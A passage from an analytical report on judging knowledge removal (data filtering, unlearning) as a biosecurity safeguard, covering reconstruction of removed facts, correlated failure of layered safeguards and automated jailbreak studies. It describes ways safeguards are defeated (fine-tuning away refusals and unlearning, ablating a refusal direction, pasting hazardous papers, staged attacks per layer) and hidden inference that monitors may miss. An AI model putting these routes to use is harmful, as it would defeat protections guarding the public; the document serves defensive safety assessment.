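O'Brien and colleagues themselves offer the best reply, which is that if a search tool can find the information, a person can use that tool directly, so the model probably adds little. This is convincing for a fact stated in one readable abstract, but less so when the material is spread over dozens of specialist papers. A novice may not know what to search for or understand the results, and a model could help with both. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that very capable models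 could learn a dangerous skill from just a few examples found through search. They did not test this, and their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters.

The developer's claim therefore has to state which tools the model can use and how much text a user can give it. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that a provider could use in-context learning to give trusted users access to dual-use knowledge, by keeping it in a separate database that the model consults only for them. The claim about ordinary users would then depend on keeping them out of the database.

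### Knowledge rebuilt from what remains

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model may rebuild a removed capability by combining harmless knowledge it has kept, such as using basic programming concepts to write a software exploit. They also warn that a model without one chemical route to a substance may find another that is harder to detect. They do not test either possibility.

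*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) precisely defines what a developer would have to achieve. Unlearning a fact is deep if the fact cannot be deduced from the facts the model retains, using a given set of rules. It is superficial if it removes the fact but leaves others that imply it. For example, unlearning that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings is superficial if the model retains the fact that they have the same father.

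That example comes from Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, who measured how much supporting knowledge unlearning leaves behind. For each of two models, they chose the 100 facts about the Harry Potter books that the model could infer in the most ways. They called each chain of facts that implies a target a supporting path. Because a chain is only as good as its weakest link, they defined the model's confidence in a path P as

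C(P) = min u(t), taken over every fact t in P

where u(t) is the model's confidence in a single fact. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any of its facts wrong or has no confidence in one. Otherwise the score is the proportion by which C(P) has fallen. An average near 1 means that unlearning has closed nearly all the routes back to the targets.

The table gives their results for one unlearning method on Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model. The last column is the share of nearby facts, outside the supporting paths, on which the model's answer stayed the same.

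| What the researchers unlearned | Average path score | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The target facts only | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| The targets and a low-cost set of facts chosen to break every path found | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| The targets and every supporting fact found | 0.999 | 0.196 |

Unlearning only the targets left many routes open in this case, but not in every case. On Qwen3.5-27B, four of the five methods scored about 0.8 when aimed at the targets alone, so unlearning one fact can accidentally weaken its neighbours. When Wang and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer weights, target-only scores on the same model ranged from −0.643 to 0.109. A negative score means the model became more confident in the supporting facts.

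These scores show whether the models still have the facts needed to infer the removed fact. The researchers did not ask the models to make that inference. Family relationships are also easier to infer than most hazardous procedures would be, because each follows from two facts by one obvious rule.

Indirect questions can test whether a fact was removed rather than whether harm is possible without it, though they seem closer to a real test. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions in six logical forms that rely on an unlearned fact without stating it. One asks on which continent a certain Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. With one method on Llama-3.1-8B, forgetting, measured as the proportion by which accuracy fell, was 63.5 percent on questions that require following a chain of facts, but only 27.6 percent on questions that require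 reasoning backwards from a false consequence. A developer who tried only the first form would have greatly overestimated the forgetting. But both forms require the supposedly removed fact, so a correct answer mostly suggests that the fact was still in the weights.

The evidence on reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, has the same limitation because it too concerns knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) reports that older unlearning methods left sensitive information in the written reasoning. Methods such as RMU also made the models considerably worse at difficult mathematics and science questions.

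None of these experiments directly tests whether a reasoning model can re-derive hazardous knowledge that is truly gone. A direct test would take a capable model trained without certain facts, let it reason at length from what it knows, and record how often it derives those facts and how much reasoning that takes. Without such results, reconstruction remains a plausible defeater, but we don't know how serious it is. The virology developer can at least let its model reason at length during recovery tests, since a test that allows only short answers would miss reconstruction.

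#### Would anyone see the reasoning?

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still be useful even if very capable models could recover the knowledge. A model that lacks the knowledge would have to reason about the restricted field at length, which would give a classifier much more text in which to spot the problem.

This reply depends on somebody reading the reasoning, as does Bruce Lee's similar argument about AI systems that lack knowledge of safety research. It can therefore support removal as one layer of an online service's safeguards but not as a standalone claim, and it does not help once the weights are public.

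Models can also make inferences without writing them down. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on distances between an unnamed city and other, named cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o learned facts about fictitious chatbots and used them to infer which chatbot had produced a set of sample responses. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability. According to the paper, fairly simple classifiers can flag some harmful reasoning when it is explicit, but hidden inference is far harder to detect.

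The Paris result gives developers who filter their data a reason not to rely on a list of removed documents, since the remaining documents may imply what the removed ones stated. But the model could name the city when asked, so an assessor might catch this kind of inference by questioning the finished model. The inference was also an easy one, because a few distances are enough to determine a location.

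### Help that did not depend on the removed facts

A novice may fail at a difficult project for reasons that have little to do with missing facts, such as planning badly, misreading an instrument or being unable to tell why an attempt went wrong. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is often a specific fact or pattern, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge work together. They point out that individually harmless pieces of knowledge can combine to produce a harmful capability.

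Removal methods are meant to preserve general skills, so a filtered model can probably still give whatever general help the unfiltered one gave. The virology developer's WMDP score does not measure how useful that help is, and O'Brien and colleagues note that causing harm may also require abilities such as working with images and using tools. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss did well on written biology questions but not on errors in laboratory protocols, which suggests that a model can know the facts without having the practical skills.

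The best reply is that general skills need facts to work on. Rathi and Radford asked their 1.8-billion-parameter models common health questions and had another AI model judge the answers. Filtering medical tokens out of the training data made the answers about ten times less correct, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A model that confused would give planning advice of little use. Still, models that small have weak general skills anyway, and the researchers asked them questions rather than giving them a project to help with. A much stronger model without virology knowledge might still notice an arithmetic mistake or suggest changing one variable at a time.

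How much this matters is best settled by an experiment with people. Researchers could give novices a harmless but similar task and divide them into three groups, one with internet access only, one with the treated model as well, and one with the untreated model as well. If p₀, p_T and p_U are the success rates of these groups, the fraction of the uplift that removal eliminated is

(p_U − p_T) / (p_U − p₀)

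Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone, 30 percent with the treated model and 40 percent with the untreated one. Removal has eliminated a third of the uplift, but the treated model still triples a novice's chance of success. Neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Rathi and Radford ran a trial of this kind. A developer that wants to claim its model cannot help should run one, because removal can produce an excellent result on a knowledge test and still leave this much uplift.

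### Hazardous and ordinary knowledge overlap

In the tiger example, the developer could have stopped the model from reasoning about tigers by removing the concept of stripes, but the model would then have understood zebras less well. The virology developer has the same problem, so its removal list will probably omit some hazardous knowledge, include some that legitimate users want, or both.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, closing nearly every route to the target facts also changed about four in five of Gemma's answers to nearby questions. Even then, they had not found every route. Their search of Gemma's own knowledge found 1,376 valid paths, whereas a search of a separate map of the facts in the books found 2,794. They were studying a closed fictional world whose full text they could analyse, and nobody has a comparable map of virology.

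Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise their lists repeatedly as they discover new ways for a harmful capability to appear. Each further round of unlearning starts from a model that the previous rounds have degraded. Removing too much can also make a model less safe. For example, a model that does not understand software vulnerabilities may fail to recognise and avoid them.

Filters can also miss relevant text. Rathi and Radford wanted to remove text that makes a model more capable in a restricted field, but they trained their filter to find text about that field. The two overlap, but some text can improve a capability without containing any of the field's facts. Small fragments can matter too. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in those documents.

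In practice, though, filters have separated hazardous from ordinary knowledge fairly well. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. Rathi and Radford's token filter slightly reduced performance in biology, the field closest to medicine, and left other subjects unaffected.

These results are encouraging, but the tests were easiest on the filters where useful and hazardous biology overlap most. To check that useful biology had survived, O'Brien and colleagues used high-school and college questions. They left out virology and medical genomics because those topics overlapped too much with the hazard benchmark, so the results don't measure what a virologist would lose. They also took WMDP as their definition of the hazard and did not try to decide where its boundary should lie. A developer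 can cite the results as evidence that elementary biology survives filtering, but not that a removal list covers everything an attacker needs.

However, the developer may not need a complete list, because it only has to remove enough knowledge to block every route to the harm. This is the idea behind the middle row of the table from Wang and colleagues. If every route depends on a fact that legitimate users rarely want, removing that fact could be enough.

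### A worked example

Imagine that a government restricts the manufacture of a fictional ceramic because forgers use it to copy official seals. Making it takes five steps:

1. Choose the clay. Any pottery book explains how.
2. Identify a special additive. Only a few old technical papers name it.
3. Work out how to fire the clay. Nobody has published the method, but someone who knows the additive's properties can calculate it using ordinary ceramics.
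4. Find out why a batch has cracked. This takes general troubleshooting skill.
5. Apply the glaze. Tile-makers use the same technique every day.

A developer removes knowledge of the additive and the firing method from its model, and the removal works perfectly. The developer keeps the model's knowledge of glazing because tile-makers need it. The table shows how the removal affects three users.

| Step | Novice with no sources | Novice with search | Expert |
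|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clay | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| 2. Additive | Stops the novice | Slows the novice, who must find and understand the papers | No effect, because the expert knows the additive |
| 3. Firing | Stops the novice, because the calculation starts from the additive | Slows the novice, though the model may do the calculation from the papers | Little effect, because the expert can do the calculation or give the model the figures |
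| 4. Cracks | No effect on the model's advice, but the novice never gets this far | No effect, and the model's advice may be valuable | No effect, and the model may save time |
| 5. Glaze | As for cracks | No effect | No effect |

For a novice with no other sources, the loss of one necessary fact is enough to prevent the harm, and the model's good advice on cracks and glazing doesn't help them cause it. But the missing fact must be one the model cannot work out from what it still knows, as is the case with the additive. If the developer had removed only the firing method, the model could have named the additive and perhaps calculated the rest.

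A novice who can search may still complete the whole process. Once they find the papers, the model can explain them, calculate the firing method, diagnose the cracks and describe the glaze. Removal means this person needs more time, and perhaps more persistence, but the model can still help them. Removal makes almost no difference to the expert, who mainly needed the model for troubleshooting, which it can still do.

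Almost anyone who can use an online model can also search the web, so few people have no sources. The first column still applies to someone who could search but would not find or recognise the right papers. An assessor therefore needs to know whether this novice could get K in a usable form, with the model's help if it has a search tool.

We can infer that a model without certain knowledge cannot help cause a harm if the actor is a novice, every known route to the harm requires that knowledge, the novice cannot find it in usable form, and the model cannot derive it. The inference fails if the actor is an expert or a group that includes one. It also fails if the actor is a novice who already has the facts but is struggling with the practical work.

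The virology developer might meet these conditions for a lone novice using a chat service without a search tool, if its testers have put relevant papers in the prompt and let the model reason at length. Adding a search tool would change the risk model, so the developer would have to test again. If the user is a trained biologist, the developer should drop the claim that the model cannot help and ask for credit only for whatever delay the removal causes.

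## Do removal and the other safeguards fail together?

If the virology developer presents removal as one layer among several, the assessor needs to know how often an attempt at misuse would get past all the layers at once. Multiplying the layers' separate failure rates could underestimate this, because the attempts that defeat one layer may also tend to defeat the others. Suppose a classifier misses 10 percent of attempts, and the treated model gives a correct and usable answer on 20 percent, which counts as a failure of removal. Multiplying gives a joint failure rate of 2 percent, but the true rate could be several times higher.

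### When multiplying is justified

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the two failures are independent. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, call two events independent if knowing that one has occurred doesn't change the probability of the other. In the example, the classifier misses 10 percent of all attempts, so independence requires that it also miss 10 percent of the attempts on which removal fails. If it missed 40 percent of those attempts, both layers would fail on 8 percent of all attempts (40 percent of 20 percent).

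Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers tested on the same inputs:

P(both fail) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the two layers, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. The correlation is zero if the failures are independent, positive if the layers fail together more often than independent layers would, and negative if they do so less often. The formula is exact because it follows from the definition of correlation, which is the difference between P(both fail) and p₁·p₂, divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of an event with probability p is √(p(1 − p)).

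With failure rates of 10 and 20 percent, the square root equals 0.12, and the joint failure rate depends on ρ as follows.

| Correlation ρ | Attempts on which both layers fail | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| −0.17 | 0% | Each layer stops everything that the other misses |
| 0 | 2% | Independence |
| 0.1 | 3.2% | |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | |
| 0.67 | 10% | Removal fails on every attempt that the classifier misses |

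A second layer can still help when its failures are positively correlated with the first layer's. At ρ = 0.3, adding removal cuts the failure rate from 10 percent to 5.6 percent. The bottom row is the only one where removal adds nothing to the classifier.

A small correlation between failures raises the joint failure rate by the largest factor when both layers are strong. If each layer fails on 1 percent of attempts and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01 percent. At ρ = 0.1, both fail on about 0.11 percent, which is eleven times as often. Developers therefore have more reason to check for correlation when their layers are strong than when they are mediocre.

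### Why hard cases produce joint failures

Software engineers studied the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, according to Knight and Leveson. Engineers hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently.

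Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled what happens when redundant programs don't fail independently. Their model relies on what later writers call the difficulty function, θ(x). Bentley, Bishop and van der Meulen, in *An Empirical Exploration of the Difficulty Function*, define this as the likelihood that a randomly chosen program will fail on the input x. The average of θ over all inputs, E[θ], is the failure rate of a typical program.

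Now take two programs written by teams that never spoke to each other. On any particular input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and nothing connects them, so both fail with probability θ(x)². The joint failure rate is the average of this over all inputs:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

By the definition of variance, the joint failure rate equals the product of the separate rates plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. A variance cannot be negative, so the joint rate is never below the product, and it equals the product only if every input is equally hard. Suppose that 90 percent of inputs have a difficulty of 0.05 and the other 10 percent have a difficulty of 0.55. A typical program then fails 10 percent of the time. Multiplying the separate rates gives 1 percent, but the variance adds 2.25 percentage points, so the joint rate is 3.25 percent. *The Effect of Testing on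 Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the problem gets worse as difficulty varies more.

Removal and a classifier are less alike than two programs written to one specification. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions developed by different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the variance becomes a covariance:

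P(both fail) = E[θ_A·θ_B] = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance between their failures is negative, and the two fail together less often than independent methods would.

An invented example shows how this could happen with removal. Half of the attempts on the virology service include a hazardous document pasted into the prompt, which makes removal much more likely to fail. The classifier might miss more of these attempts because the documents look like ordinary science, or catch more of them because there is more hazardous text to recognise. The example assumes that the two layers fail independently among attempts with a pasted document, and also among attempts without one.

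| Kind of attempt | Removal fails | Classifier fails, if documents are hard to judge | Classifier fails, if documents are easy to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a document | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Without one | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Average | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Both layers fail | – | 8% | 4% |

Multiplying the averages gives 6 percent in both cases. An assessor who knew only the averages could not tell whether that estimate was too high or too low.

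### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published what became the classic test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from one carefully checked specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

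Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The excess could be much larger than tenfold for individual pairs. One program failed on 2,297 cases and another, from the other university, on 936. If their failures were independent, we would expect about two joint failures, but there were 325. The correlation between their failures works out to only about 0.22, which again shows that a modest correlation can greatly increase joint failures when failures are rare.

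Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. About half of all the faults affected at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may have been harder than others, so different people made mistakes in the same places.

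Knight and Leveson tested one small application and said that the result might not extend to others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Later specialists accepted the main point. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, write that using several versions clearly increases reliability somewhat, but that the versions can't be assumed to fail independently. An engineer therefore has to assess how dependent the versions are, which they describe as hard.

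The experiment also bears on how developers test safeguards. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set of 200 acceptance tests to avoid filtering the same faults out of all of them. A developer that tunes its removal method, refusal training and classifiers against a single collection of virology questions loses this protection. All three layers may then work well on those questions but share weaknesses on whatever the collection leaves out.

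### Seven safeguards around a language model

According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, security researchers routinely recommend stacking safeguards around language models but had not measured whether any two of them fail on different inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to measure this using seven safeguards and two open-weight models from 2023: Vicuna-7B, which complies with harmful requests fairly easily, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses them much more often.

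The seven safeguards were:

- a filter that blocks prompts with improbable wording
- a statistic that looks for odd tokens
- a guard model, which is a separate classifier that reads both prompts and responses
- a probe on the model's activations at a middle layer
- a similar probe at an early layer
- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- an aggregator that slightly scrambles several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the responses

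An automated attack then searched for ways to get answers to 100 harmful requests, in three separate runs for each safeguard.

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people confuse three quantities when they ask whether safeguards fail together.

| Quantity | What the attacker does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Tailors a separate prompt to each safeguard | Whether the same harmful requests can get past both |
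| Prompt-level co-failure | Sends one prompt to both safeguards | Whether the same prompt defeats both, which is what the formula with ρ describes |
| Assembled-stack residual | Attacks the complete system | How often an attack on the real service succeeds |

None of these can substitute for another. For example, an attacker might be able to get a request past each of two safeguards with a different prompt tailored to each, but each safeguard would catch the prompt that beats the other. The pair would then have high co-vulnerability and low co-failure.

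#### Correlation without any safeguards

On the first measure, the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model had correlations between 0.488 and 0.646 on Vicuna. These correlations are not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses, because some requests are easier to get Vicuna to answer with or without a safeguard. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack three times on Vicuna with no safeguard, the results of the runs correlated with each other at 0.620 on average.

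Only five pairs of safeguards had correlations above 0.620, the highest by 0.026. The three estimates behind the 0.620 figure differ by up to 0.094, so an excess that small is not meaningful. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore could not attribute the shared failures to any particular pair of safeguards. They stress that the safeguards were not independent, since a correlation near 0.6 is far from zero. After they controlled for how often the undefended model complied with each request, the average correlation fell by 71 percent. This closely resembles Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which software versions fail together only because some cases are harder than others.

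The results on Llama-2 were too unstable to support a conclusion. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 requests, and the correlation between repeated runs ranged from 0.171 to 0.504.

The reason two layers fail together matters to a developer trying to fix the problem, but not to someone who only wants to know the risk. If the joint failures come from easy requests, replacing one classifier with another may not help much. Removal might help, because it could make those requests harder for the model to answer.

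#### Safeguards that do nothing

On the second measure, the failures of the wording filter and the early probe correlated at 1.000, but this meant very little because neither safeguard blocked anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed put 800 attack prompts through every safeguard, and these two let through exactly what Vicuna would have answered anyway. The guard model blocked 786 of the prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the undefended model on the same prompts to show whether a safeguard did anything. For removal, the matching comparison is the untreated model. If that model also gives a useless answer to a prompt, the treated model's failure to help is no evidence that removal worked.

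#### The complete stack

The third measure shows how inaccurate an estimate from multiplying success rates can be. Without the guard model, the attack succeeded against each of the other six safeguards 65 to 75 percent of the time. Multiplying the six rates gives about 14 percent, but when Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together, 57 percent of attempts succeeded.

Most of this error comes from counting the same thing repeatedly, as when a developer credits removal twice. Even with no safeguards, Vicuna resisted the attack on 26 percent of attempts. Each of the six rates already includes this resistance, so multiplying the rates counts it six times.

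Counting the requests that got past every safeguard in the separate tests gave a better estimate, 47 percent, but this was still too low. The same method also gave too low an estimate for each of the four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked together. Safeguards can interact, because one that changes the prompt or the response also changes what the next one checks.

Failure rates also depend on the attack. The guard model let through 3 percent of attempts by the first attack but 19 percent by a second, in which another language model rewrote the requests. The second attack tried only a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. A correlation measured against one kind of attack may therefore not hold for another.

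#### How much this says about removal

None of the seven safeguards removes knowledge, and neither model had undergone unlearning or training on filtered data. The study is therefore indirect evidence about removal, and it could mislead in either direction.

Removal may share fewer weaknesses with the other safeguards than they share with each other. Classifiers and refusal training both depend on recognising a hazardous request, so the same disguise may defeat both. A model that truly lacks the knowledge does not need to recognise the request, because a disguise cannot supply missing facts. But some unlearning also seems to depend on recognition, and wording that hides the topic from a classifier might fail to set off the kind of trigger that Shone and Dunlap found. Any claim that this kind of unlearning fails independently of a classifier therefore needs testing.

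Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that their approach is least informative about the strongest safeguards. The guard model failed so rarely under the first attack that its correlations with the other six were all close to zero, between 0.014 and 0.110, so they are little evidence of whether it shares a weakness with them. A very successful removal method would be equally hard to assess this way.

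### What removal shares with each of the other layers

An assessor can also look for causes that would defeat removal and another layer at the same time. Four such causes seem likely for the virology service.

#### One list of hazards

A developer has to decide what counts as hazardous before it can filter its data, train a classifier, or teach the model what to refuse. Siddiqui and colleagues write that control through training data requires finding nearly all the material behind a capability, and that refusal training also depends on identifying the unwanted behaviour. If the developer's experts leave out a technique, the filter may let papers about it into the training data, the classifier may be trained without examples of it, and refusal training may not cover it. A question about that technique could then get past all three safeguards.

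O'Brien and colleagues built and tested their filter using the same collection of documents, the hazardous biology collection that accompanies WMDP. A language model extracted key terms from its 24,453 documents, and the filter searched for those terms. The fine-tuning attacks and the open-book test also drew on this collection. This is reasonable in a research study, which has to define its target somehow. In a safety case, a gap in the collection would weaken the filter and also keep the tests from detecting the weakness.

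Two separate lists would help, but they might not be independent. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made the same mistakes. Two groups of virologists who learned from the same textbooks might likewise overlook the same technique.

#### Fine-tuning access

A customer who can fine-tune the virology model may weaken its refusals and reverse unlearning in one step, even unintentionally. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking, the training that scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, quickly stopped working. The filtered models' scores on biological threats did not change.

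Unlearning that only hides the knowledge therefore probably shares this weakness with refusal training, but filtering does not when the customer trains on harmless text. Classifiers are less exposed if the customer uses the developer's fine-tuning service, because the developer can keep using them to screen the fine-tuned model's inputs and outputs, and can also screen the training data.

#### Stolen or published weights

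Someone who runs the model on their own computers faces no identity check, classifier or risk of a ban, so these safeguards all fail together, however well each one works on the developer's service. Refusal training is still in the weights, but the attacker can undo it, and most unlearning, by fine-tuning.

Rare events such as weight theft can dominate the joint failure rate. Suppose 1 percent of attempts come from people with stolen weights. The classifier fails on all of these attempts and on 5 percent of the others. Unlearning fails on 90 percent of the attempts with stolen weights and on 10 percent of the others. Even if the two layers fail independently within each group, the joint failure rate is about 1.4 percent, more than twice the product of their average failure rates. Nearly two thirds of the joint failures come from attempts with stolen weights.

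Filtering is also most useful after a model is stolen, when it may be the only safeguard still working, provided that the thief does not also get a copy trained without filtering.

#### One team and one set of tests

Using the same test for every layer can bias the developer's estimates for all of them in the same direction, even though it doesn't cause the layers themselves to fail. For example, one red team might test the treated model, the refusals and the classifiers, and use the same AI grader to judge whether each answer was harmful. If the grader wrongly marks a correct answer about an obscure virus as harmless, it will record a success for the safeguards when all of them have failed.

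Alotaibi and Ahmed found errors of this kind. One of the two researchers judged 618 responses without seeing the AI grader's verdicts and considered 494 harmful, compared with 402 under the automated labels. They had deliberately included many difficult responses, so the gap would be smaller in an ordinary sample. Judging virology responses may be harder still, because a grader needs specialist knowledge to tell a correct protocol from one that only looks plausible.

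The table sets out what removal shares with each of the other layers, along with a way to reduce the overlap.

| Other layer | What could defeat it together with removal | Removal methods most exposed | What would reduce the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Fine-tuning, even on harmless data | Unlearning | Filtering, or no fine-tuning access |
| Input and output classifiers | A hazard missing from the shared list | All, but filtering and unlearning most directly | A second list from other experts |
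| Identity checks and access tiers | A stolen account belonging to a vetted researcher | Removable modules, and any service that also offers an untreated model | Keeping full versions on a separate system with its own checks |
| Monitoring and bans | Stolen or published weights | Unlearning, and any method if the thief also gets an untreated copy | Filtering, with no untreated copy |

### Evidence that the layers fail differently

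O'Brien and colleagues provide the best evidence that removal and another safeguard can make up for each other's weaknesses. They compared filtering, circuit breaking and the two together. Filtering alone gave less protection than circuit breaking alone when the prompt contained 16 worked examples of hazardous questions and answers, but more, on average, against prompts optimised by an automated search. Models with both safeguards resisted the worked examples and were harder to attack by altering their activations directly. On the other tests, they did about as well as models with one safeguard.

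Fine-tuning on harmless text defeated only circuit breaking, while an abstract in the prompt defeated only filtering. Littlewood and Miller's covariance can be low or even negative in this situation, because the cases that are hard for one method are easy for the other.

An attacker can exploit this by attacking in stages, which probably explains why no model withstood the combined attack. The fine-tuning would have disabled circuit breaking, and the abstract would then have provided what the filter had left out. Layers with different weaknesses protect well against someone who tries a single method, but much less against someone who can find and combine a method for each layer. Such an attacker needs access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, so the result is less worrying for a service that offers neither.

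Circuit breaking is also a change to the model's weights. The experiment shows that two safeguards inside a model can complement each other. It does not measure how either would combine with a safeguard outside the model, such as a classifier or an identity check.

There is some weaker evidence that removal and refusal use different mechanisms. Refusal in many language models depends largely on one direction in their activations, and deleting that direction stops them from refusing. In a small 2026 experiment, the tester looked for this direction in six versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned by a different method, and found one that worked cleanly in only one version. Deleting it reduced that version's refusal rate from 98 percent to zero but did not bring back its answers to the WMDP biosecurity questions. An attack that switches off refusals may therefore leave unlearning in place.

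That result comes from one model and covers only one way of attacking refusals. When the tester fine-tuned the same model on unrelated mathematics problems, its biosecurity score rose from 34 to 58 percent, which fits the earlier findings of Łucki, Wei and colleagues on recovery. Unlearning also seems to have damaged refusals in some of the other versions. One of them complied with most harmful requests, although the original model had refused 98 percent of them. A developer that adds unlearning to a model should therefore retest its refusals afterwards.

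#### Does removal give monitors more to detect?

A user who wants virology help from a model that lacks the knowledge has to supply it. They might paste in papers, run many searches or upload a training dataset, all of which the developer's monitoring could detect. Rathi and Radford make a related argument about the long reasoning a model would need to work out the facts itself. If this is right, the attempts that defeat removal are the ones that classifiers catch most easily, and the two layers fail together less often than multiplying their separate failure rates would suggest.

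The argument is plausible for an online service, but neither O'Brien and colleagues nor Alotaibi and Ahmed tested removal together with a classifier. Hazardous papers may also look much like the papers that vaccine researchers paste in every day, which could make these attempts harder to classify.

### Measuring the overlap directly

The virology developer could measure the correlation on its own service. It would have the classifiers record their decisions without blocking anything, so that every attempt reaches the treated model. Virologists would judge whether each answer was correct and usable. Suppose the classifiers miss 100 of 1,000 attempts, removal fails on 200, and both fail on 50. If the failures were independent, we would expect both to fail on 20 attempts. The correlation in this example is 0.25.

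The developer should run the same attempts on the untreated model, if it has one, to see which questions the model would answer badly with or without removal. It should also report results separately for ordinary users, customers with fine-tuning access and people who have stolen the weights, because an average over all three would hide cases where several layers fail at once. Finally, it should have a red team attack the complete system, because when Alotaibi and Ahmed tested layers separately, the results underestimated how often attacks on the whole stack succeeded.

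Even if the developer saw no joint failures in 1,000 test attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, assuming the test attempts resemble real ones. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low, and that subjective arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted. So a developer who needs to show a joint failure rate of one in a million cannot do so by multiplying two rates of one in a thousand, unless they have strong reasons to rule out the shared causes.

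## How can the credit be calculated?

The credit for removal is the risk with all the other layers in place, minus the risk once the developer adds removal to them:

credit = R(others) − R(others and removal)

On this definition, removal earns credit only for stopping attempts that get past the other layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed give an equivalent rule for two safeguards. If the first fails on a share p₁ of attempts, adding the second lowers the failure rate by

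p₁ × (1 − P(second fails, given that the first has failed))

Suppose the virology developer's refusals, classifiers and identity checks together let through 10 of every 100 attempts, and removal on its own would stop 80 of the 100. If removal stops 8 of the 10 that get through, its credit is 8 percentage points. If it stops only 2 of them, its credit is 2 points, because the other layers would have stopped the remaining 78 of the 80 anyway.

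These credits do not add up to the total reduction in risk. In the first case, removal and the other layers together cut the failure rate by 98 points, from 100 percent to 2 percent, assuming that a model with no safeguards would help with every attempt. But adding removal last cuts the rate by only 8 points, and adding the other layers last cuts it by only 18, because each mostly stops attempts that the other would also have stopped. The reductions each would achieve alone add up to 170 points, which is more than the whole risk. A credit applies only to one combination of safeguards, so the assessor has to recalculate it when the developer changes a classifier or opens a fine-tuning service.

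### The uplift model

A failure rate measures how many attempts get through, but not how much harm follows. Clymer and colleagues connect the two with an "uplift model" in their example safety case for misuse safeguards. In this model, safeguards delay novices, who might eventually get round them but may give up first. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

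The calculation goes as follows.

1. **Baseline risk.** Experts estimate how many attempts novices make each year, how much damage a success would do, and how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of time with no AI assistant.
2. **Pre-mitigation time-cost curve.** Using the results of capability tests, the experts estimate the chance of success again, this time for a novice with an assistant that answers every request.
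3. **Safeguard evasion cost.** A red team tries to get a set of harmful requests past the safeguards, and the developer records how long this takes.
4. **Willingness to pay.** The experts estimate how long novices will keep going before they give up.
5. **Post-mitigation risk.** The developer adds the evasion time to the curve from step 2, works out how many novices would persist for long enough to succeed, and subtracts the baseline. What remains is the uplift.

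Each of the three risks (with no assistant, with an unguarded one and with a guarded one) has the form

R = a · D · ∫ p(t) · f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to work. Only p(t) differs between the three. The formula that Clymer and colleagues print for the baseline contains the pre-mitigation curve, but this seems to be a misprint, since they define a separate curve for novices with no assistant.

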